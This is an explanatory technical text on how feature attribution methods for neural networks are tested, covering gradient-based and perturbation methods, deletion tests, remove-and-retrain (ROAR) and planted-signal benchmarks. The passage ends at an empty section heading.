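# Remove-and-retrain and planted-signal tests of feature attribution methods

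## What feature attribution methods claim and what a test of them needs

A feature attribution method takes a trained neural network and one input, and scores each feature of that input for its importance to the network's output. The features are pixels in a photograph, words in a text, or columns in a table of records. The scores for one input form an attribution map. For images, this is also called a saliency map and is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. A developer may want a map because they suspect that a classifier relies on the wrong thing, and a doctor may want to know which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

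An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of pixel values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and computes a score for each class. Let $f(x)$ be the score for one class, say "dog". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) trained such a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, then mapped individual photographs by computing how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. A bright pixel in the map means that a small change there would move the dog score more than an equal change at a dark pixel. This claim about the network is hardly open to doubt, because the computer calculates the derivative exactly. But people also read the map as showing that the network relied on the bright pixels to reach its answer, and that is doubtful.

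### The methods

The map just described is the input gradient:

$$R_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that if the score were a weighted sum of pixels, the magnitude of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one photograph, and the gradient gives that function's weights. For colour images, they took the largest magnitude across the colour channels.

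Gradient times input multiplies the signed gradient by the value of the feature:

$$R_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The motive again comes from linear models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that people debug these models by looking at the product of each coefficient and its feature value. The gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network.

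Both methods have a blind spot where the function goes flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable case, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the standard network operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, so the feature plainly matters. But the climb ends at $x = 1$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, and both methods give the feature a score of zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input:

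$$R_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over half the line and 0 over the rest, which gives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change in output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, so by the formula a pixel that is already black gets a score of exactly zero, however the network uses it.

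Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass that computes the gradient. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, gives the rule. Suppose a ReLU receives the value $z$ in the forward pass and the gradient signal $g$ in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes $g$ on if $z$ is positive and passes zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation passes $g$ on only if $z$ and $g$ are both positive. Dropping the negative signals can make the picture cleaner, but the result is generally no longer the derivative of the network's score.

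Raw gradient maps of images look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, made $n$ copies of the image, added random noise $\epsilon_j$ to each, and averaged the maps. Write $g_i$ for the gradient, or for any other base method. SmoothGrad and its two relatives are then:

$$\text{SmoothGrad: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_i(x+\epsilon_j) \qquad \text{SmoothGrad-Squared: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_i(x+\epsilon_j)^2 \qquad \text{VarGrad: } \mathrm{Var}_j\big[g_i(x+\epsilon_j)\big]$$

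The noise usually has a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The three formulas can give very different results. If the gradient at a pixel alternates between +1 and −1 across the noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives it about 0, while the squared and variance forms give it about 1. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the squared and variance forms are nearly equal wherever the mean gradient is small.

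The name SmoothGrad is also used for different formulas. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the squared form was never published as a method, yet was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. Sarpong and Commey (2026) define SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They observe that only the signed version is the exact gradient of a function, which is a blurred copy of the network's function.

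Grad-CAM works further up the network. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, and Grad-CAM takes those of the last convolutional layer. With $A^k_{uv}$ for the value of map $k$ at grid position $(u,v)$ and $Z$ for the number of positions, it computes:

$$R_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

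Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, then applies a ReLU to keep only evidence in favour of the class. It enlarges the resulting small grid to the size of the photograph, which is why its maps show smooth blobs instead of speckle.

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the image and watched the classifier's output. The score of a patch $p$ is the drop in output when a neutral value, such as grey, replaces it:

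$$R_p(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

Occlusion maps depend on the size of the patch being covered. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the map highlighted the main subject of a photograph only with larger patches. Occlusion also misses redundant evidence. If either of two patches is enough for the network to recognise a dog, covering one at a time changes nothing, so both score zero.

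LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) switches many random combinations of features off, records the network's score each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and let $x_z$ be the altered input. LIME chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\Big(f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

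where $\pi_x(z)$ counts altered inputs more heavily the closer they are to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The fitted weights are the attribution scores.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is

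$$R_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in $v$ when feature $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Exact computation needs $2^n$ evaluations of $v$, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. With more features, people estimate the values by sampling. The common method, KernelSHAP, runs LIME's regression with specific weights and no penalty, and converges to the Shapley values with enough samples.

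### A linear model with three inputs

Suppose the model is $f(x) = 5x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.5x_3$, and the input is $(0.2,\ 2,\ 20)$. The output is $1 + 4 + 10 = 15$. Suppose also that the three features average 0, 2 and 19 across the dataset.

| Input | Value | Dataset average | Gradient | Gradient × input | Gradient × (input − average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
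| $x_3$ | 20 | 19 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The gradient ranks $x_1$ first and $x_3$ last. Gradient times input reverses that order. The last column shows what integrated gradients, occlusion or SHAP would return with the dataset average as the baseline. It gives a third order, with $x_2$ last because its value is typical of the dataset.

All three columns are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient shows which input would move the output most per unit of change, and the products show how much of this particular output each input accounts for, relative to zero or to the average. The gradient also depends on the choice of units. If $x_3$ is measured in units a thousand times larger, its value becomes 0.02 and its weight 500, so it moves to the top of the gradient ranking while its product stays at 10. This matters less for images, because pixels all share one scale. Ancona and colleagues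 illustrate the difference between gradients and products with two investments. The one with a tenfold return has by far the larger gradient, but the other, which returns 1.05, holds a hundred times as much money and produces most of the final capital.

So a disagreement between two methods is not by itself evidence against either. A test has to specify what the scores should predict.

### Looking sensible, and being right about the model or the data

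People ask at least three questions about an attribution map, and often conflate them. The first is whether the map looks sensible to a person. The second is whether it reflects what the model being explained uses, which is usually called faithfulness. The third is whether it picks out what is informative in the data for any model that might learn from them.

Whether a map looks sensible is the easiest property to check and the weakest evidence about the network. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and they used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a localisation contest. They got 46.4% of the test images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, which was respectable for a network trained without boxes. But the contest tested only whether the boxes were in the right place. A network may well rely on the background, and then a faithful map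 should look wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlights the leaf. The method may be at fault, or the network may use leaves to recognise butterflies, and nobody can tell which by looking at the picture. Ancona and colleagues add that judging by eye favours methods whose maps match human expectations, possibly at the expense of methods that follow the network more closely.

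The difference between the model and the data is easier to overlook. Suppose that in some dataset $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$. The models $3x_1$ and $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ then give the same output on every record. A faithful map of the first model must assign $x_2$ zero, because the model doesn't use it. Yet $x_2$ contains as much information about the label as $x_1$. Features are redundant when they contain the same information about the label, and a model can then use one and ignore the rest. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

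SHAP has two versions, which differ on this point. One computes $v(S)$ by overwriting the absent features with reference values, and in the example it gives all the credit to $x_1$. The other uses the model's expected output given the features that are present. Since knowing $x_2$ amounts to knowing $x_1$, this version gives half the credit to $x_2$, which the model does not use. Sarpong and Commey describe an ongoing dispute over which version is better. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend overwriting for almost all purposes, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the expected output for risk management, because overwriting queries the model at combinations of values that never occur. Overwriting seems better for finding out which features a given model uses, but the objection about impossible combinations is serious and returns below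 in another form.

### Testing without an answer key

Checking whether an attribution map is correct requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which features the model uses. Nobody has this knowledge for a trained network, because although all the weights can be read, there are millions of them and they interact. Hooker and colleagues note that if we knew what was important to the model, we would not need to estimate it.

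A single number per feature may also be too little to describe how removing features changes the output. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, and remove a feature by setting it to zero. Removing either feature alone lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. Scores that match the single removals add up to 2, so no pair of scores fits all three removals. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for the five methods they compare, the scores match the effect of removing each possible group of features only when the model behaves linearly.

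Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, or from the side effects of altering the input. One axiom requires that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. Axioms rule out some methods but still leave a choice among others. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ and the Shapley rule splits it evenly. In the same paper, they call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and offer four repaired versions. Even a correct uniqueness proof would not show whether the top-scored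 pixels are the ones a given network depends on.

Experimenters have found two ways to work around the lack of known correct attributions. The first is to remove the pixels that a method scores highest, since accuracy should fall if those pixels matter. The simplest version, the deletion test, removes them from the test images and measures how far the original model's accuracy falls. This test suffers from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. A network that has never seen photographs with thousands of grey holes may fail because of the holes, whatever they cover. Hooker and colleagues therefore removed the top-scored pixels from the training images as well and trained new networks from scratch, a method they call remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They compared the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels. For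 several popular methods, removing the top-scored pixels reduced accuracy less than removing random ones. They acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that the attribution map described. If accuracy holds up, the map may have been wrong, or the new network may have found the same information in redundant pixels that the old one ignored. ROAR therefore partly measures what information the data contain, as well as what the original model uses.

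The other way is to plant a known signal in the data. Experimenters add a feature that is tied to the label, such as a small coloured square in the corner of every dog photograph, and train a network on the altered data. Then they run a reliance check, which uses no attribution method. They paste the square into photographs of cats and see whether the network classifies them as dogs. If it does, part of the ground truth is known, and a faithful map should rank the square near the top. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text, due to Bastings and colleagues, in which the planted signal is a word or short pattern of words. The model being explained is not replaced by a retrained one, so the worry about retraining does not arise. But the check shows only that the network uses the square, not that it uses nothing else, so a map that also highlights the dog's ears is not necessarily wrong.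 The network was also deliberately trained to rely on a conspicuous feature, and a method that finds the square may still miss the fainter, more scattered cues that networks pick up from ordinary photographs.

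## 2002–2018: How attributions were judged before retraining tests

Between 2013 and 2017, papers that proposed attribution methods supported them mostly with example pictures. Some added proofs, a score for locating labelled objects, or a survey of people. Deletion tests first appeared in 2015. A few researchers also built tests with a known answer, partly by borrowing from feature selection, the older field of choosing a small set of inputs on which to train a model.

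### Pictures and people's judgements

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, recall that researchers at first tested attribution methods mostly by eye, with a good deal of confirmation bias. Looking at the maps can still expose a failure. If a method returns the same map for "dog" and "cat" on a photograph containing both, the map cannot explain why the two scores differ. A map can also suggest something to check. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the smallest region of a photograph that, when blurred, stops the network from recognising the object. For a picture of chocolate sauce, this region covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. They then edited the picture by hand and found that hiding the spoon did lower the score more than hiding the jar, which supported the method.

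Some researchers tested attribution maps by surveying people. In *Grad-CAM* (2017), Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps of photographs containing two kinds of object, and asked which object each map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation, and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. But a map could help people identify the right object by tracing its outline, whether or not the network used that outline. A survey is therefore a good test of whether people can read a map, but provides little evidence of faithfulness.

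### What the axioms prove

Axioms provide a way to judge attributions without relying on how they look to a person. Sundararajan and colleagues require completeness, equal scores for networks that compute the same function, and three other properties. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. A feature on which the function does not depend must get a score of zero. If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs. Integrated gradients has all of these properties, while the plain gradient fails on the flat function discussed above.

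They also rely on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing. It singles out path methods, which add up gradients along some route from the baseline to the input. Take $f = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The straight route gives each feature 1/2. A route that first raises $x_1$ and then $x_2$ gives $x_1$ nothing, since the gradient for $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which is zero on that leg. All the credit then goes to $x_2$. Both answers are complete. To choose between them, Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry axiom, under which interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores, and this selects the straight line. (As noted above, the uniqueness claims later needed repair.)

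These results describe how the scores relate to the function and the baseline. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in output, but a method that assigned the whole change to one arbitrary pixel would also meet this requirement. The axioms also do not determine whether a black image is the right baseline, although choosing another changes the scores.

### Overlap with labelled objects

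Attribution maps can be scored on datasets with hand-drawn boxes around objects. The usual procedure keeps the brightest part of the map, fits the tightest box around it, and compares this with the hand-drawn box. The map succeeds if the area the boxes share is more than half of the area they cover together. Fong and Vedaldi ran this test on about 50,000 photographs, with three rules for choosing which part of the map to keep: a cut-off on brightness, a share of the map's total energy, or a multiple of its mean. They tuned the cut-off for each rule on separate images.

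| Method | Error, brightness rule | Error, energy rule | Error, mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 46.0% | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2% | 47.0% | 42.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Occlusion | 51.2% | 49.4% | 48.6% |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 44.0% | 43.1% | 43.2% |

Their own method comes first under the brightness rule and third under the mean rule, although the maps are the same.

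In a simpler version, the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the object. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 27.9% on the test images, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Guided backpropagation scores 32.7%, only 4.8 points above this baseline, while the gradient scores 36.4% and occlusion 44.5%.

The more basic problem is that a method can locate objects without reflecting what the classifier uses. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a second network to produce maps for a given classifier and class. Their first version learned to ignore the class and always marked the dominant object. They fixed this by sometimes supplying a false class, for which the correct map is empty. The final version got 36.7% of bounding boxes wrong, close to the 34.3% of a system trained on boxes,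 which is an impressive result for locating objects.

A faithful map may highlight pixels outside the object. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) studied a network that reads handwritten digits. Much of its evidence that a digit is a 3 lies in the blank area on the left, where an 8 would have strokes. A test that rewards scores on the ink would penalise a map for correctly highlighting this blank area.

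### The deletion test, step by step

For this reason, Bach and colleagues edited the digits instead of using object outlines. They were proposing layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back from the output through the layers. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs, roughly in proportion to their contributions, so that the pixel scores add up to the class score.

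Their test, pixel flipping, codes white as −1 and black as +1, then flips chosen pixels by multiplying them by −1. They computed a map for each test digit, flipped the highest-scored pixels first, and recorded the network's output as the number of flips grew. The output for the true class fell fast, but it fell much more slowly when they flipped pixels with scores near zero. They also flipped random pixels for comparison. Flipping the high-scored blank pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, as expected from the map.

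Digits are convenient because nearly every pixel is black or white and so has an obvious opposite. Photographs have no such opposite, and Bach and colleagues already saw the difficulty: a grey box hides a flower well, but not a grey road or the fur of a koala. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced the pixels with noise. Their procedure, region perturbation, works as follows:

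1. Divide the photograph into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of it, and rank the patches by the attribution map.
2. Replace the top patch with random colours and record the network's score for the class it had predicted.
3. Go on to the next patch, without restoring the first, until 100 patches (15.7% of the photograph) are noise.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, ten times in all, and average over 5,040 photographs per dataset.

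They summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ for the number of replacements, and angle brackets for the average over images,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big]\Big\rangle$$

If a score of 0.9 falls to 0.5 and then to 0.3, the drops are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the AOPC is 0.33. If the score instead falls to 0.8 and then to 0.3, the AOPC is 0.23. A map therefore gets a higher AOPC for putting the most damaging patches first, even when the same patches have been removed by the end.

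Samek and colleagues compared LRP, the gradient, and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, against a random ordering of patches. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. On one dataset, SUN397, the gradient did worse than random order. Their explanation is that the network had learned from a different collection of photographs, so its local slopes are poorly trained around SUN397 images. The gradient also measures the effect of small changes, while the test makes large ones, so the result may reflect the mismatch in the linear example above more than a defect of the gradient.

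Several of the people who ran the region perturbation test had also invented LRP. They argue that the test is not biased towards LRP because it doesn't depend on the principle behind the method, which seems fair. Two years later, Sundararajan and colleagues rejected LRP because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. LRP had therefore done well on the leading empirical test but failed the leading set of axioms, and neither result refuted the other.

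### Images unlike anything the network has seen

In 2017, three groups objected that deletion tests are subject to the distribution shift described above. Sundararajan and colleagues were less concerned about it for linear models, which are too simple to give strange outputs when an input is edited.

Dabkowski and Gal argue that every way of removing evidence also adds some. If green replaces part of a picture, the network may detect grass and raise its score for animals that often stand on grass. In an extreme case they show, a mask with an almost invisible effect on a photograph of a tabby cat stops the classifier from recognising the cat. Fong and Vedaldi found such masks when searching for small deletions that lower the score. In one photograph, their search drew sharp artificial shapes in the sky instead of deleting a pole. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup.

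These masks were found by searching for whatever lowers the score. A deletion test does no such search, so ordinary attribution maps should cause less extreme artefacts. Still, the examples show that the score can collapse while the object remains clearly visible, so a drop in score is not enough to show that the deleted pixels mattered. Comparing the result with deletion in random order helps only if random patches confuse the network about as much as a method's patches do.

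Fong and Vedaldi, like Dabkowski and Gal, tried to make the edits gentler by using blur in place of flat colour and forcing the masks to be smooth. Fong and Vedaldi also shifted the image slightly at random, so that the mask could not depend on exact pixel positions. But blur removes little from a picture of a seashore, which has few fine details. For evaluation, Dabkowski and Gal used crops instead of masks. They cut out the smallest rectangle containing the whole highlighted region, enlarged it, and gave it to the classifier. Their measure is $\log a - \log p$, where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the picture (counted as at least 0.05), $p$ is the probability of the class, and lower is better. A crop covering a quarter of the picture scores −1.28 if the class has probability 0.9, while the whole picture scores 0.11 at the same probability. A crop contains no noise or grey holes, but it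 includes every pixel in the rectangle, so the measure ignores how a map ranks the pixels inside.

The choice of replacement adds error to a deletion test and also affects which attribution method scores best. Picard and colleagues ranked over 15 attribution methods with deletion tests on more than 2,000 photographs, and the ranking changed greatly with the replacement. They also prove that the problem exists for linear models. The earlier example, $f = 5x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.5x_3$ at $(0.2, 2, 20)$, shows why. Setting each feature to zero lowers the output by 1, 4 and 10, the same order as gradient times input. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature moves the output by 2.5, 1 and 0.25 on average, the same order as the gradient. Replacing each feature with its dataset average gives the third column of the table. Each of the three attributions scores best on the deletion test that matches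 its own definition, even though no distribution shift is involved.

Their measurements of the shift are partly reassuring. They judged how unusual an edited image was by its distance from its nearest neighbour in the network's representation. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from the early steps, when the images were still fairly normal. The reverse test, insertion, starts from a blank image and adds the top-scored pixels, and most of its score came from highly unusual images. The 2017 objection is therefore probably strongest for tests that remove or hide most of the picture. Hooker and colleagues answered it by retraining the network.

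### Gene selection and deliberately useless features

Retraining after removing features was already an established technique in feature selection. *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* (Guyon, Weston and colleagues, 2002) used it to choose a handful of genes for a diagnostic test from measurements of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Its method, recursive feature elimination, repeatedly trains a linear classifier, scores each gene by the square of its weight, and removes the gene with the lowest score. Retraining matters because two genes that carry the same information may share the weight between them, and when one is removed, the other can take over its role.

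On leukaemia data, classifiers using two genes selected in this way made no errors when each was trained on all patients but one and tested on the one left out. A method that ranked genes one at a time by correlation made one error at best, and needed 64 genes to do so. On colon cancer data, four genes gave 98% accuracy, against 86% for the correlation method. The paper also checked whether the genes were biologically plausible, but had no known set of correct genes to compare them with. The procedure produces its own ranking, whereas ROAR judges rankings produced by other methods. The procedure would also be far too slow for photographs, because it would have to retrain the model after removing each pixel.

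A year later, a competition at the NIPS machine learning conference tested feature selection methods on data in which some features were known to be irrelevant. In *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, Guyon, Gunn and colleagues describe five two-class datasets to which they had added artificial features, called probes. They drew the probes at random from distributions resembling those of the real features, but with no information about the label. A good selection method should discard most of the probes.

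| Dataset | Task | Features | Probes | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcene | Mass spectrometry | 10,000 | 30% | 100 |
| Dexter | Text classification | 20,000 | 50% | 300 |
| Dorothea | Drug discovery | 100,000 | 50% | 800 |
| Gisette | Digit recognition | 5,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Madelon | Artificial | 500 | 96% | 2,000 |

The organisers created the useful features in Madelon as well as the useless ones. According to Guyon's description of the data, the examples form 32 clusters at the corners of a five-dimensional cube, and each cluster has a random label. Five features give an example's position in the cube, and 15 more are linear combinations of those five. The answer key therefore separates 20 useful features from 480 useless ones, but does not specify which of the 20 a model should use.

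Seventy-eight research groups took part. The winning entry, by Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang, used 80.3% of the features on average, and 47.8% of those were probes. Its error rate, averaged over the two classes, was 6.84%. Another entry by Neal used only 4.7% of the features, of which 2.9% were probes, and had an error rate of 8.20%. The winners sometimes compressed all the features into a few hundred combinations before training, which probably explains part of the high share of probes. The scoring also put accuracy first and used the feature and probe counts only to break ties. Chen and Lin, who came third, say in *Combining SVMs with Various Feature Selection Strategies* that they concentrated on getting the lowest error rate.

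The organisers knew that the probes were useless for predicting the label, but they did not know whether a trained model would ignore them. If a model uses probes, a faithful attribution map should assign them some importance. Marking that map wrong would judge it by what is predictive in the data rather than by what the model uses.

### Models and data with a known answer

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), tested it on models simple enough to read directly. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words per prediction. They then asked LIME for ten words per review and counted how many of the words the model had used were among them. LIME found over 90% for both kinds of model, while random choice found about a fifth. A greedy method that removed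 one word at a time did much worse on the trees than on the regressions, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. The test has very clear ground truth, but it covers only models that need little explanation, and LIME's own linear form suits the logistic regressions.

Two further experiments used models that were not directly interpretable. One labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. A simulated user had to identify these predictions by looking only at the explanation and discounting the untrustworthy words in it. The user did better with LIME's explanations than with those of the other methods. Because the ground truth was established by deleting words without retraining the model, the 2017 objection applies in principle, although a review with missing words is a less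 strange input than a photograph with missing regions.

In the other experiment, they added ten artificial features to the data. Each appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but equally often in both classes in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests until they had two with nearly the same validation accuracy and test accuracies at least five points apart. The simulated user had to choose the better forest from explanations alone, by distrusting the artificial features. These features were already a planted spurious signal, but the experiment measured whether the user chose the better forest, not whether each explanation was correct.

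Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, planted a signal in images to test a way of training networks to ignore features that a person has marked as irrelevant. The method penalises large input gradients on those features. They put a 4 × 4 grey square in a random corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images, its shade was $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so the square alone revealed the answer. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network did far worse on the test images than in training, which shows that it had relied on the square. Penalising gradients in the corners restored much of the accuracy. These decoy digits include everything a test of attribution methods needs, a planted signal and a check that the network relies on it, but the paper used them to judge the training method.

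Their other image dataset shows the redundancy problem. It consists of 5 × 5 colour images in two classes. Images in one class satisfy two rules: the four corners share a colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. Images in the other class satisfy neither. Both LIME and input gradients pointed to the corners. When the researchers penalised gradients at the corners, the network learned the top-row rule instead. Knowing how the data were made is therefore not enough to tell which rule a given network used.

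*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) compared attribution methods on synthetic data. Each example has ten features, only some of which determine the label. In one dataset, the odds of a positive label are $\exp(x_1x_2)$, so neither feature predicts anything without the other. In another, the first feature selects which of two groups of four other features determines the label, so the relevant features vary between examples. The researchers trained a network on each dataset and recorded how highly each method ranked the relevant features. Their own method did best on the dataset where the relevant features vary, and tied for first with SHAP and the backpropagation method DeepLIFT on the product dataset.

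Researchers who tested attributions against an answer key of relevant features took the network's low error as sufficient evidence that it used the right features. Even if it did, the answer key can mark a correct score wrong. For example, at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 0.01$, the gradient of $x_1x_2$ is 0.01 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. A small error in the network could easily give an irrelevant feature a gradient above 0.01. The gradient method would then rank $x_1$ below that feature, which the test counts as a mistake, even though the gradient correctly shows that a small change in $x_1$ has almost no effect at that point.

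### Two warnings about the methods

Other researchers looked for properties that a sound method should have whatever the right answer is. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant $m$ to every input and changed the network to cancel it. A neuron in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$. If its input becomes $x + m$ and its bias $b - w \cdot m$, it computes exactly the same value as before:

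$$w\cdot(x+m) + b - w\cdot m = w\cdot x + b$$

The two networks therefore give the same output and the same gradients for every image, but gradient times input changes from $x_i g_i$ to $(x_i + m_i)g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient. Choosing a drawing of a cat as $m$ could make a cat appear in the map of a handwritten digit. Integrated gradients passed if its baseline was the black image, which shifts along with the data, and failed if the baseline stayed at zero. The test exposes a dependence on what counts as zero, the same dependence that made the columns differ in the linear example. It cannot show whether a method finds the right pixels, since a method that always ranked them from top left to bottom right would pass.

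In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps for the same image before and after. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed markedly. Guided backpropagation maps stayed much the same after the upper layers were randomized, and still looked like a drawing of the object's edges. Such a map cannot explain how the trained network tells classes apart, however convincing it looks. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels and checked whether their maps differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

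An attribution method has a serious problem if its map barely changes when the network's weights do. But passing the test requires only that the map change, so a method that assigned new random scores for each network would pass.

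## 2018–2019: Remove-and-retrain and the comparison with random guessing

Sara Hooker, Dumitru Erhan, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and Been Kim introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, at a 2018 machine learning workshop in Stockholm. A fuller version, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, appeared at NeurIPS in December 2019. All four had worked on the 2017 test that adds a constant to every input. With ROAR they set a harder standard, requiring a method to find important pixels more accurately than random guessing does.

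### The procedure

ROAR needs a set of labelled images and an attribution method. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images. Use it to compute an attribution map for every training image and every test image, explaining the score of whichever class the network predicts.
2. In each image, replace the top-scored fraction of the pixels with the channel mean, a flat colour made from the average red, green and blue values.
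3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and take the average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels replaced.
5. Do the same with two rankings that ignore the network. One is random. The other comes from a Sobel filter, a standard formula that gives high scores to the edges in a picture.

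Lower accuracy is better, because a network should do badly if it has to learn without the pixels that matter. Write $A(g,t)$ for the average accuracy after removing the fraction $t$ of the pixels that method $g$ ranks highest. The method beats random guessing at that fraction if

$$A(g,t) < A(\text{random},t)$$

How far accuracy should fall depends on how the information is spread over the pixels, which nobody knows in advance. ROAR therefore compares rankings only with one another, at the same $t$.

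Training from scratch is meant to remove the distribution shift that deletion tests introduce. A new network can learn to ignore the replacement colour, but it might still infer the class from the shape of the grey region, a problem known as mask leakage.

Hooker and colleagues measured how much retraining matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The original network classified 76.7% of the unaltered test images correctly but only 0.5% of the altered ones, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost therefore reflect information that the new networks could not recover. With this many pixels replaced, a deletion test without retraining mostly measures how poorly the network handles images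 unlike those it was trained on.

### A toy problem with a known answer

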